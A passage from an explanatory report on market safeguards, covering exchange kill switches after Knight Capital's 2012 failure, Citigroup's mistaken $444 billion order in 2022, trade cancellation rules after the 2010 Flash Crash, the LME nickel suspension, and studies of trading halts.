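In 2012, the Industry Working Group proposed a stronger kill switch than the exchanges eventually built. Each exchange would have calculated every member firm's net purchases or sales in each stock and added up the amounts regardless of direction. A firm that had bought a net $600 of one stock and sold a net $400 of another would have had an exposure of $1,000. The exchange's system would have warned a firm approaching its limit and automatically shut it off if it went over. The firm could have reconnected only after an authorized person there spoke to the exchange.

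By this measure, Knight's exposure reached $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for every minute of the failure. Suppose the exposure had grown evenly. If all the orders had gone to one exchange with a $1 billion limit, it would have shut Knight off after about seven minutes. If they had been split equally among four exchanges, each with that limit, none would have acted for 27 minutes, by which time Knight's exposure would have reached $4 billion. The group therefore suggested studying a combined control at the clearing agencies, which process trades from all the exchanges. It also advised exchanges to make sure they knew whom to call at each firm when they suspected a problem.

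The working group wanted these limits to be compulsory, but a year later the exchanges still had no common system. In September 2013, after a fault interrupted trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks, the SEC (2013) announced that the exchanges would file rules for kill switches. That November, FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure* described the stock exchanges as still working towards a consensus.

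The result was a set of separate, optional tools. When a firm using Nasdaq's version for stocks exceeds the exposure limit it has chosen, the exchange disables the firm's connections and cancels its open orders (Nasdaq, 2014). With the version for options, which the SEC approved in a notice (Federal Register, 2015), the firm sends a message asking Nasdaq to remove its quotes and orders, and cannot send new ones until the exchange restores access. A tool of this second kind would have helped Knight only if someone had decided to send the message.

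The New York Stock Exchange added its own risk limits after the SEC (2020) approved them in April 2020. A firm can choose whether the exchange warns it, blocks its new orders or cancels its existing ones when it exceeds a limit. According to the exchange's proposal to the SEC, all orders pass through the risk checks, so a firm that sets no limits gains no speed. The exchange later said in the Federal Register (2024) that these controls supplement a firm's own and do not by themselves satisfy the market access rule.

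A kill switch stops a program from trading but leaves the firm with the positions it has already built. If someone had disconnected Knight after five minutes, it would still have had roughly $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they accumulated at the average pace. The FIA, a futures industry association, told the CFTC that kill switches can serve as a last resort but are "not a panacea", and it preferred checks close to each trading program that can detect unusual activity early. A market maker that suddenly disconnects also leaves fewer bids and offers for everyone else. This is a reason to use narrower limits first, but Knight had no working limit on the router, so even a crude shutdown would have been much better than none.

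Regulation SCI deals with the exchanges' own software. Exchange systems had failed twice in the months before Knight's failure. In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, Schapiro attributed all three failures to basic "technology 101" problems. When the exchange BATS tried to list its own shares, an error in new auction software sent part of its matching engine into an endless loop. When Facebook's shares were due to open on Nasdaq, the software recalculated the opening price every time someone cancelled an order, and new cancellations kept arriving before it could finish.

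The SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. It covers exchanges, certain private venues, clearing agencies and the processors that distribute market data. These organizations must test their systems, maintain backups, correct faults and report serious ones to the SEC. The regulation has not prevented every failure, since the NYSE's missed opening auctions of 2023 and the false price bands of 2024 both came from organizations it covers.

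The regulation would not have applied to Knight's router. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted that several of Knight's failings, such as installing code without a second check, resembled what the SEC wanted exchanges to prevent, but that the proposed regulation did not cover brokers in general. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew that proposal in June 2025.

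The European Union placed more detailed duties on trading firms, in rules that have applied since January 3, 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on any or all venues. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, something Knight's staff could not do in the first minutes. Another provision, which fits Knight's fault more closely, requires a firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat an execution. When the program reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

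The market access rule does not cover US futures, although the Flash Crash began in a futures contract. In 2015 the CFTC proposed *Regulation Automated Trading*, which would have required futures trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to have their own controls, including a way to cancel a program's orders. Trading firms objected most strongly to a provision that would have let the government inspect their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC softened that provision in 2016 and withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

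Its replacement, adopted in December 2020, consists of three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before they trade, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. Each exchange decides how to meet these requirements. The CFTC gave up direct requirements on trading firms in return for rules that exchanges can adapt as technology changes.

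Futures traders still had kill switches after the withdrawal. Markets Media had reported years earlier that all the futures brokers who contributed to an industry response already had a kill switch or another way to stop orders. But the withdrawal left more of the detail to the exchanges and firms, and Knight had also been free to decide which of its systems needed a limit.

### Citigroup's order of May 2, 2022

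Ten years after Knight's failure, Citigroup's London trading business had many of the controls that Knight had lacked. These controls stopped most of a mistaken $444 billion order, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes.

Two British regulators investigated, and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms.

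On the morning of May 2, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The tool for working out how many shares of each company to sell was unavailable, so the trader selected a ready-made index in the order entry system. The screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

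The trader checked the size, but a second fault hid the mistake. The field that should have shown the order's value relied on an outside price feed that was not working, so the system used minus one as the price. It multiplied 58 million units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

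At 8:56 a warning appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss all at once with one button. Another button cancelled everything. The trader dismissed the soft blocks without reading the whole list. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because the price feed was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

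| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they left the entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

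Automatic limits and rejections blocked about 94 percent of the order's value, but the remainder was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Only $1.4 billion was actually sold, largely because the trader had chosen, for reasons unrelated to safety, an algorithm that spread the orders over the whole day. An algorithm designed to sell quickly could have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell within five minutes to just over 4 percent below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

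Citigroup's New York desk had the most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket of orders, but London did not. The only limit on the total there was a soft one of $100 million. The hard block on each order was $2 billion, so the trader could send an order in one company's shares 34 times as large as the whole intended sale.

Citigroup staff had also loosened another control, which suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, they raised the limit from 5 to 15 percent, and they did not review it again until after the accident. On May 2 the control stopped only eight orders.

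Two teams were supposed to watch for such mistakes. The team responsible for Citigroup's internal trading desks was on leave, and from 8:48 the desk that normally monitored clients' orders was covering for it. Within six seconds of the orders' arrival, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all traceable to one trader. The covering desk did not pass them on. Although the cause was on their own monitoring system, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling.

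The second team watched for disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order. The team sent an e-mail about the other eight at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had answered. The Prudential Regulation Authority found a similar weakness in an accident at Citigroup in May 2018 that cost $2.7 million. Staff had to work through alerts in sequence because the system did not rank them by size, and they did not notice one about a large sale until after the market had closed.

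The trader discovered the error at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen showed that Citigroup had an $800 million bet on falling share prices, and the figure was growing quickly. It should have shown a bet of about $1 billion on rising prices. The trader went back to the entry system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

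This override worked because the trader recognized the order and could cancel it without repairing any software. Unlike the override at Knight, it dealt directly with the cause. Luck also helped, since the trader was checking something else at the time. At 8:56 the same trader had overridden the automated system's warnings, which let the order through. A system that lets people overrule its limits relies on their judgment when they are most likely to be wrong. The hard blocks worked because the trader could not dismiss them.

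The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its rules for algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Authority. The Authority considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018.

Citigroup changed the most important limits within two weeks. It cut the hard block on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5 percent. On May 13, 2022, it gave the London desk a $4 billion hard block on the value of a whole basket, a control the New York desk had had since May 2013.

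## Halts and cancelled trades decided by people

Citigroup's trader could cancel the orders still waiting but could not take back the $1.4 billion of shares already sold. Exchange officials, by contrast, can void completed trades, and they can stop trading in a stock when they judge it necessary. The SEC can stop trading in one stock or, unless the president objects, in all of them. Since 2010, regulators and exchanges have replaced much of this judgment with fixed thresholds, largely because of how the exchanges cancelled trades on the evening of the Flash Crash.

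### Who can stop trading

An exchange can halt a stock under its own SEC-approved rules, even if the price has not reached any threshold. *2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020) gives two common reasons for doing so, which are that a company is about to publish important news and, on the NYSE, that buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. FINRA, the CFTC and the futures exchanges can also stop trading in an emergency, and the primary listing exchanges can halt a stock overnight at their discretion.

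The SEC's own powers come from Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

| Power | Time limit | The president's part |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| Suspend all trading | 90 days | The SEC must notify the president, who can block the decision |
| Issue an emergency order | 10 business days at first | No approval needed beforehand |

Before stopping all trading, the SEC must also consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC, unless the emergency leaves no time.

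The SEC often uses its power to suspend trading in a stock. It suspended trading in 48 stocks between March 1 and July 7, 2020, many of them because of doubtful claims about the pandemic. Applied BioSciences, for example, had announced that it was selling coronavirus test kits for home use. The SEC stops trading in such cases because investors may be relying on false information, regardless of how the price is moving. It doesn't have to prove fraud first, although an enforcement case often follows.

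The SEC did not use its power to halt all trading during the Flash Crash, or in 1997 and 2020, when automatic thresholds stopped the market. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the exchanges themselves decided to close, and they reopened on September 17. In September 2008 the SEC used its emergency powers more narrowly, to temporarily ban short selling of financial companies' shares. Short sellers sell borrowed shares because they expect the price to fall.

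A suspension of all trading could prevent every investor in the country from selling shares for three months, which is why the law involves the president. Because it requires a vote at the SEC, calls to three other agencies and a message to the White House, it cannot stop a crash that lasts minutes. A suspension is better suited to an attack or a breakdown that makes normal trading impossible for days.

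### How an exchange cancels a trade

An exchange can void a trade as "clearly erroneous" if the price was so far from the market that it must have been a mistake. A broker that took part in the trade can ask for a review, and investors have to go through their brokers. On the exchange MIAX Pearl Equities, for example, the broker fills in an online form (MIAX Pearl Equities, 2022). An exchange officer can also start a review.

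The officer compares the price with a reference price, which is usually that of the last trade before the disputed one. Seven months before the Flash Crash, the SEC (2009) announced common thresholds for the exchanges. During regular hours, an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price was at least this far from the reference price:

| Reference price | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
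| $25 or less | 10% |
| More than $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| More than $50 | 3% |

If a stock last traded at $40, a broker could ask for a review of a customer's subsequent sale at $37.90, but not at $38.10. The percentage thresholds doubled before the opening and after the close. In events involving five or more securities, the threshold was 10 percent for all of them.

The exchange generally had to start its review within 30 minutes of the trade and decide within another 30. The deadlines matter because the other party needs to know whether the trade still counts. A buyer, for example, may already have resold the shares or used them to hedge something else.

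In 2010 these thresholds were minimums. Officials could not cancel a trade that was closer to the reference price than the threshold, but they could choose a higher percentage and let more bad trades stand.

### The evening of May 6, 2010

As the stock market closed on May 6, officials from the exchanges began to discuss which of the afternoon's trades to cancel. They decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. if the price was at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40, as Schapiro (2010) explained in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The usual threshold for an event of that size was 10 percent.

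Most of what is known about the decision comes from a Senate Banking Committee hearing two weeks later, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Eric Noll of Nasdaq told the senators that the discussions had lasted many hours. The exchanges wanted investors to bear the consequences of their own orders, but they also thought the market had stopped working properly for a time. Noll admitted the cutoff they chose was more arbitrary than they would have liked. Schapiro, whose agency had not chosen the cutoff, said it "feels quite arbitrary".

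The exchanges cancelled almost 21,000 trades, about 59 percent of them on Nasdaq. This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the cutoff for cancelling trades mattered. Two investors each bought 1,000 shares of a stock that had traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., and both sold them at $39 after it recovered.

| | Bought at $16.40, 59% below | Bought at $16.00, 60% below |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase | Stands | Cancelled that evening |
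| The sale at $39 | Stands | Stands |
| Position after the cancellations | A profit of $22,600 | 1,000 shares sold that the investor does not own |
| If the price is $41 the next day | Still a profit of $22,600 | Buys 1,000 shares to deliver and loses $2,000 |

The second investor paid 40 cents a share less and ended up $24,600 worse off. Terrence Duffy of CME Group described this danger at the hearing, saying that a trader goes home believing everything is settled, and an overnight cancellation then leaves the trader exposed to a rising price. Among the sellers, the one who sold at the lower price did better. The seller at $16.00 got the shares back, while the seller at $16.40 received $23,600 less than the shares had been worth at 2:40.

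Many real investors were in the second seller's position. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 percent in three and a half minutes and recovered to close above $60, but people who sold near the bottom got nothing back because the price had not fallen nearly far enough for their trades to be cancelled.

Senator Jim Bunning, who had worked in the securities business for 31 years, objected to all the cancellations. The sellers had chosen to use market orders, and Bunning called the decision a "bailout of sellers". Larry Leibowitz of the NYSE's parent company agreed that professional investors should pay for their mistakes. But many of the sellers were small investors with stop-loss orders in large companies, and Leibowitz said they could not have expected a price 99 percent lower.

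Leibowitz had the better argument about the one-cent trades, since a market maker's stub quote was never a serious bid. His argument is weaker for a trade at 60 percent below the earlier price, where the buyer may have taken a real risk while almost everyone else was leaving the market. Schapiro acknowledged that cancelling such trades discourages people from buying when buyers are most needed.

Some evidence suggests that this happened on May 6. The joint report of the CFTC and SEC staff, as quoted by FOW, lists possible trade cancellations among the things firms considered when deciding what to do after their systems had shut down. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) also concluded that the unclear cancellation point had added to traders' uncertainty. Traders were guessing in the afternoon at a decision that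 officials did not make until the evening. Neither document measures how many bids the market lost for this reason.

The futures exchange in Chicago cancelled no trades that day. Every order there had a price limit, and the exchange had announced beforehand how far a price could move before it would consider cancelling trades. For the E-mini, that threshold was 6 points, the same as for the five-second pause. Futures traders could therefore buy near the low without worrying that the exchange would cancel their trades.

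### Fixed thresholds after 2010

The exchanges filed new rules on June 17, 2010, and the SEC approved them on September 10, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). If an event involved 20 or more securities, the exchanges would cancel all trades at least 30 percent from the reference price. For 5 to 19 securities, the threshold was 10 percent. The exchanges had to act without waiting for a request and could no longer choose a higher threshold. The new rules also removed "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances" as a reason for departing from the thresholds.

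On May 6, 2010, a 30 percent cancellation threshold would have returned shares to people who sold Procter & Gamble near its low. It would also have cancelled the purchase at 59 percent below the reference price. Someone who sold at 29 percent below would have had no remedy, but traders would have known the threshold in advance.

The rules left some judgment to officials. When an event involved 20 or more securities, the exchanges still had to agree on the reference price and the period to review. Some commenters on the proposal feared that this would cause the same confusion as before. BATS replied that the delay on May 6 came from arguing about the percentage threshold for cancelling trades, not from choosing the reference time, and that the new rules set that threshold in advance.

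Four commenters wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. In the example above, the investor who bought at $16 would have paid closer to $40 but would not have owed shares after selling the ones they bought. This would have removed the worst effect of cancellation, though someone would still have had to decide the right price. The SEC approved the rules without this change and said it would keep working on improvements.

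Others pointed out problems with fixed numbers themselves. One commenter preferred general principles, because a stock's price may move a long way for good reason if it rarely trades or the company has just published news. Another noted that a trader could cause a bad trade in one more stock to push the number of stocks in an event over the limit, raising the threshold for all of them from 10 to 30 percent.

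Knight Capital's failure tested the new rules in August 2012. The firm's router had traded 154 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six of them. The 2010 rules allowed special treatment for a system fault only if it was in an exchange's system, so the fault in Knight's own software did not qualify. The remaining trades stood, and Knight bore the loss.

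Cancelling more of Knight's trades would have moved its losses to the people on the other side. Most of them had probably traded at ordinary prices with no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and many may already have used the money or the shares. In May 2010 the exchanges had spent hours choosing a cutoff for cancelling trades after they knew who would gain from it. In 2012 they already had a cutoff, set nearly two years earlier, which made it easier to refuse a large firm in trouble.

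Officials had less need to cancel trades once the LULD price bands were in place. Some firms had suggested from the start that trades inside the bands should always stand, but the exchanges first wanted to study how the bands and the cancellation rules worked together, and they did not make the change until 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) approved it for one exchange on September 1, and the others adopted the same rule.

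| | On May 6, 2010 | From September 2010 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for a crash in 20 or more stocks | 10% or any higher figure | 30% | Trades inside the price bands stand |
| Who sets the line | Officials, after the event | The rules | The rules |
| What officials still decide | The percentage, the reference price and the period | The reference price and the period | Whether one of a few exceptions applies |

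The last column describes regular trading hours. Trades before the opening and after the close can still be reviewed, because the daytime bands do not apply then.

The exceptions apply when price bands are missing or wrong. Officials can still review trades in securities that have no bands, such as warrants, and trades that happened outside the bands because of a fault at an exchange. They also cancelled trades after the missed auctions of 2023 and the incorrect bands of 2024.

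A third exception covers price bands that a computer calculated correctly from a wrong reference price. NYSE Arca gave several examples in a Federal Register notice (2022). Suppose a company whose stock closed at $5 replaces every ten of its shares with one. Each new share should be worth about $50, but somebody overlooks the change and the stock opens at $5. The processor then publishes bands of $4.50 and $5.50, and everyone who sells inside them loses about nine-tenths of the shares' value. An officer can recognize the mistake, use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

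This is the best case for human judgment because the software cannot detect the error, while a person who knows about the share exchange can see it at once. The question also has a factual answer that both sides of the trade can check.

### Nickel, March 8, 2022

Officials at the London Metal Exchange (LME) faced much harder decisions on March 8, 2022, and no faulty program was involved. The price of nickel had more than doubled since March 4. Russia, a large producer, had invaded Ukraine in February, and some firms had bet heavily that nickel's price would fall. As it rose, these firms had to provide more collateral or buy nickel to close their bets, and their buying drove the price up further.

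The LME had price bands to slow such moves, but its staff could adjust or disable them. In the early hours of March 8, the employees on duty disabled the bands while prices were moving fastest. Finextra's *FCA hits London Metal Exchange with £9.2 million fine* reports that their training had covered only two causes of a disorderly market, mistaken orders and rogue algorithms. Genuine orders were driving this price up, so the employees let it rise without alerting senior managers.

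After the morning session, the LME suspended nickel trading until March 16. It also cancelled every nickel trade made that day before the suspension, according to City AM's *FCA fines London Metal Exchange £9.2m over 2022 nickel volatility*. Unlike the US exchanges in 2010, it didn't try to separate mistaken prices from real ones. The price rise had threatened several of the exchange's member firms with default, as Mishcon de Reya's *FCA imposes £9.2 million fine on London Metal Exchange for market disorder* (2025) explains. The cancellation relieved these firms but took away the profits of those who had sold nickel at the high prices.

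Two of the losers, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, went to court. The High Court dismissed their claims, as Macfarlanes' *FCA Fines London Metal Exchange in First Enforcement Action against RIE* recounts, and in October 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal. The judges had to decide only whether the exchange had acted lawfully, not whether cancelling a whole day's trades was the best choice.

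The FCA investigated the LME's controls and extended the period under investigation back to January 2018, more than four years before the crisis. It found that switching off the bands had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. In March 2025 it fined the LME £9.2 million, its first fine against a British exchange. The fine would have been £13.2 million if the LME had not agreed to settle early.

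The fine is consistent with the judgments, because the courts examined the decision to cancel and the FCA examined the weaknesses that came before it. The FCA did not rule on whether the price bands would have prevented the crisis, a point the LME emphasized in its reply, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025). Bands can slow a price movement, but these buyers needed nickel to close their bets and would probably still have needed it an hour later.

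No one had written a rule for this situation, and if the exchange had lacked the power to cancel trades, several of its members might have failed. That is a strong argument for leaving some discretion to officials. But the officials were choosing who would bear a very large loss, and some of the exchange's own members stood to lose. The courts found the choice lawful, but a decision made under these conditions will always look suspicious to the people who lose money from it. The legal challenge also took more than two and a half years to resolve.

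The staff's earlier decision was worse, because they removed an automatic limit in the kind of situation it was meant for. Better training might have helped, as might requiring them to call a senior manager first. The LME also now limits daily moves in the price of nickel to 15 percent from the previous close, a safeguard that depends less on the judgment of whoever is on duty at night.

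## What studies find about the effects of halts

Trading stops only when a market is already in turmoil, so researchers have to estimate how the same day would have gone without the halt. Similarly, they can only estimate how March 8, 2022, would have gone with the London Metal Exchange's price bands switched on. Most researchers find that a short pause in one stock gives buyers time to gather and helps traders find a price that lasts. They disagree about whether trading is calmer afterwards and about how often the prospect of a halt makes traders rush to sell.

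### Why buyers might return and sellers might rush

In a crash, people who think a stock is cheap may still not buy it. While the price is jumping by several dollars a second, a market order could fill at almost any price, and a limit order is most likely to fill when the stock is about to fall further. Waiting is safer for each buyer, but the fall gets worse when they all wait. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argue that a well-designed halt may help a market absorb a very large wave of orders because it reduces uncertainty about the price buyers will get. During the halt, buyers can see where the price is heading and bid before trading resumes. The five-second futures pause in the Flash Crash fits this account.

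The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the opposite danger in 1994. If investors know that trading will stop at a certain price, those who need to sell that day will try to sell before the price gets there. Their sales push the price towards the threshold and may cause a halt that would not otherwise have happened. China's regulator blamed this "magnet effect" in 2016. Exchanges could weaken the effect by making halts random, as Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) note in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the European Union's securities regulator.

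Which of these effects is stronger depends partly on why people are selling. Better-informed buyers can use a pause to correct a panic or a mistake, but a halt only delays a fall caused by bad news.

### A model of the rush to sell

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a halt can cause a rush even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. The steps are clearest in an early version with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

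The model has one stock, which pays a dividend at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how large the dividend will be. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. This is safe as long as they can trade, because they can sell a few shares each time the price falls and never owe more than their assets are worth.

In the model, trading stops for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The halt prevents optimists from selling to limit their losses, so any who still owed money at that point could be ruined before trading resumed. The optimists therefore stop borrowing and give up shares. Only the pessimists can take over these shares, so the price has to fall until they are willing to hold them.

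Suppose optimists value the stock at $110 and own 90 percent of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $90 and own the rest. While trading is open, the price is roughly the wealth-weighted average of the two values, or about $108. When trading stops, the price falls to $90 because the pessimists' valuation alone sets it. The $18 drop equals the optimists' share of the wealth times the $20 gap between the two values. If the groups were equally rich, the drop would be about $10. A halt therefore lowers the price most when pessimists own little of the wealth.

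The optimists expect this and start to repay their loans before the price reaches the threshold. To do so they have to sell shares, which moves the price closer to the threshold and gives them more reason to sell. Bad news that would barely move the price in the morning can move it a long way when a halt is near. The rule raises the chance of reaching the threshold most when the price is fairly close to it. It hardly changes that chance when the price is far away, and makes no difference at the threshold itself, where a halt is certain.

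In the model, the halt makes the largest price swings within a day rarer but medium-sized ones more common. If regulators choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far in years without a halt, they will underestimate how often it will fall that far once the halt exists, and may set the threshold too tight.

Whether a halt helps or hurts investors depends on why they trade. Some trade to share risk, for example by selling shares to someone who can better afford a loss. A halt prevents these trades, and in the 2017 version of the model it leaves investors worse off. Others trade because they are wrong about what the stock is worth, and a halt can keep them from making trades they would regret. In the 2024 version, which includes both motives, a halt can help or hurt investors overall, depending on which motive matters more.

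Investors in the model always know the price at which they can trade, so the model omits the problem that Greenwald and Stein wanted halts to solve. It therefore covers the possible harms of halts but leaves out most of their possible benefits. Its halt also lasts until the end of the day, like those triggered by the second threshold in China's 2016 rule or the 20 percent threshold in the United States. A five-minute pause is much less risky for an investor who has borrowed money.

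### Single-stock pauses in New York and Tokyo

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared pauses in Nasdaq stocks to large price moves that occurred before the pause rules existed. They started with 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, under both the stopgap rule and LULD, and kept 195 after excluding stocks with too little trading and pauses less than two hours apart. The earlier price moves were 1,755 moves of more than 5 percent in five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much trading changed from an hour before each event, then subtracted the change around the earlier moves from the change around the pauses.

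For about half an hour after a pause, prices were twice as volatile as after the earlier moves. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for an hour. But the pauses encouraged people to trade against the price move, buying after a fall and selling after a rise. Traders seem to have meant the orders they entered during a pause, since they later cancelled about 70 percent of them, compared with more than 80 percent on ordinary days. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) still concluded in the final version, *How effective are trading pauses?*, that pauses help traders find the right price but do not calm the market.

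Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the opposite in Tokyo. The exchange there delays trading in a stock if the next price would be too far from the last one. It widens the permitted range every three minutes, and trading starts as soon as the price is inside the range. For instance, Toyota's shares closed at 6,309 yen on March 12, 2020, and the orders waiting at 9:00 a.m. the next day would have matched at 5,850. The exchange delayed trading for nine minutes while new orders arrived, and the stock opened at 5,926.

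The Tokyo exchange sets the permitted price range in yen rather than as a percentage. A range of 30 yen is 3 percent of the price of a 1,000-yen stock but only 2 percent of the price of a 1,500-yen stock, so bad news that moves both by 2.5 percent will pause only the second. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news. They had about 873,000 daily observations of the 500 largest listed companies from 2014 to 2021, and about 9 percent included a pause at the morning opening.

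After allowing for the news, Kasahara and Yamada found that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31 percent and narrowed spreads by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The effect on volatility weakened during the morning but was still about 10 percent an hour and a half later. A simple comparison that ignores the news makes pauses look harmful in these data, because stocks that paused were more volatile afterwards than stocks that did not.

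The order records also show that this happened because traders entered many limit orders against the price move during a pause, often at better prices than the market was offering. By the time trading resumed, these orders had reversed about 14 percent of the move. Pauses worked less well after price falls, in very volatile stocks and on days when the whole market had moved sharply, which suggests that traders are least willing to buy during a pause on the days when sellers most need buyers.

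### Why the results conflict

The two studies measure different things. All the stocks in the Tokyo study traded under the same pause rule, so comparing them cannot reveal any nervousness that the rule itself causes whether or not a stock pauses. Hautsch and Horvath compared years with a rule to years without one, so their results include any such nervousness. A pause could therefore calm a stock while having the rule makes trading more volatile.

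The pauses in Tokyo also differed from those in the United States. Most Tokyo pauses came at the opening, after moves of a few percent in the shares of large companies, and half ended within three minutes. American pauses last at least five minutes and usually follow a larger move in the middle of trading. Kasahara and Yamada add that LULD pauses mostly affect small companies, though Hautsch and Horvath's sample leaned towards larger ones because it left out stocks with little trading.

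The American study compares pauses under the stopgap rule, which required a move of at least 10 percent, with earlier moves that needed to exceed only 5 percent. Some of the extra volatility after pauses may therefore reflect larger shocks. Hautsch and Horvath checked that average volatility, spreads and volume were similar in the two periods, but this does not show that the individual events were similar. The Tokyo study is more convincing about the effects of a short pause after a modest shock, but it offers little evidence about a crash.

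Guillaumie and colleagues covered more markets but had a weaker comparison. They recorded 8,896 halts on 20 European trading venues between April and December 2016. For about half of these, they could compare the ten minutes before and after the halt.

| | Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | Tokyo, 2014–2021 | Europe, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Large moves before the rule existed | Stocks less likely to pause because of their price | The same stock before the halt |
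| Volatility afterwards | About twice as high | About 31% lower | Slightly lower |
| Spreads afterwards | About 20% wider | Narrower | Slightly wider |
| Finding the right price | Better during the pause | No clear difference once trading starts | Better during the halt |

The European changes were small. Volatility fell by an average of 1.7 basis points over ten minutes. Spreads were 3.4 basis points wider in the first two minutes after a halt, but only 0.8 basis points wider over the full ten minutes.

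Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this the halts caused. A halt comes at the peak of a price move, and volatility usually falls after a peak whether or not trading stops. For example, on June 24, 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, spreads in stocks that halted several times in a row were 60 basis points narrower after the last halt than before the first. The halts may have helped, but investors had also had time to absorb the result of the vote.

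The evidence on prices is stronger, because Guillaumie and colleagues could compare the auctions that end halts with the auctions exchanges hold every day at noon. They measured how far prices before a halt failed to predict the price ten minutes after it, and how much of that error the auction removed. Auctions at the end of halts removed about 34 percent of the error, compared with 12 percent for noon auctions.

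Another study, by Brugler and Linton, compared London stocks that halted with stocks that nearly did, such as a stock that moves 9 percent when the threshold is 10 percent. They found that a halt may not improve trading in the stock itself. But when the market was falling, halts kept poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. In rising markets, halts had the opposite effect.

These studies also use different measures of success. A pause can bring the price closer to its lasting level but widen spreads, so it may help long-term investors while hurting someone who has to trade in the next ten minutes.

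### Evidence on the magnet effect

Hautsch and Horvath found signs that traders on Nasdaq rushed to trade before a pause. Volatility was unusually high for half an hour before a pause, and trading volume began to rise about 20 minutes before. But spreads had already widened by about 10 percent 45 minutes before the pause. That is hard to explain as a reaction to the threshold, because both American pause rules used only the last five minutes of prices, and traders could rarely have known so early that a pause was coming. Some of the apparent magnet effect is probably due to the approach of an unusually large shock.

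The number of shares on offer near the best prices also rose by about 25 percent before a pause. Hautsch and Horvath think the rule encourages some traders to trade against a price move, because they know a pause will protect them if the move becomes too large. This is the opposite of a magnet effect, and the two may occur at the same time.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short halts on two large European exchanges and found that traders did not rush to trade as prices neared the thresholds that trigger a halt. Trading became slower and less aggressive, and falling prices began to recover. The result was the same where the thresholds were public, so it does not appear to depend on some European exchanges keeping theirs secret.

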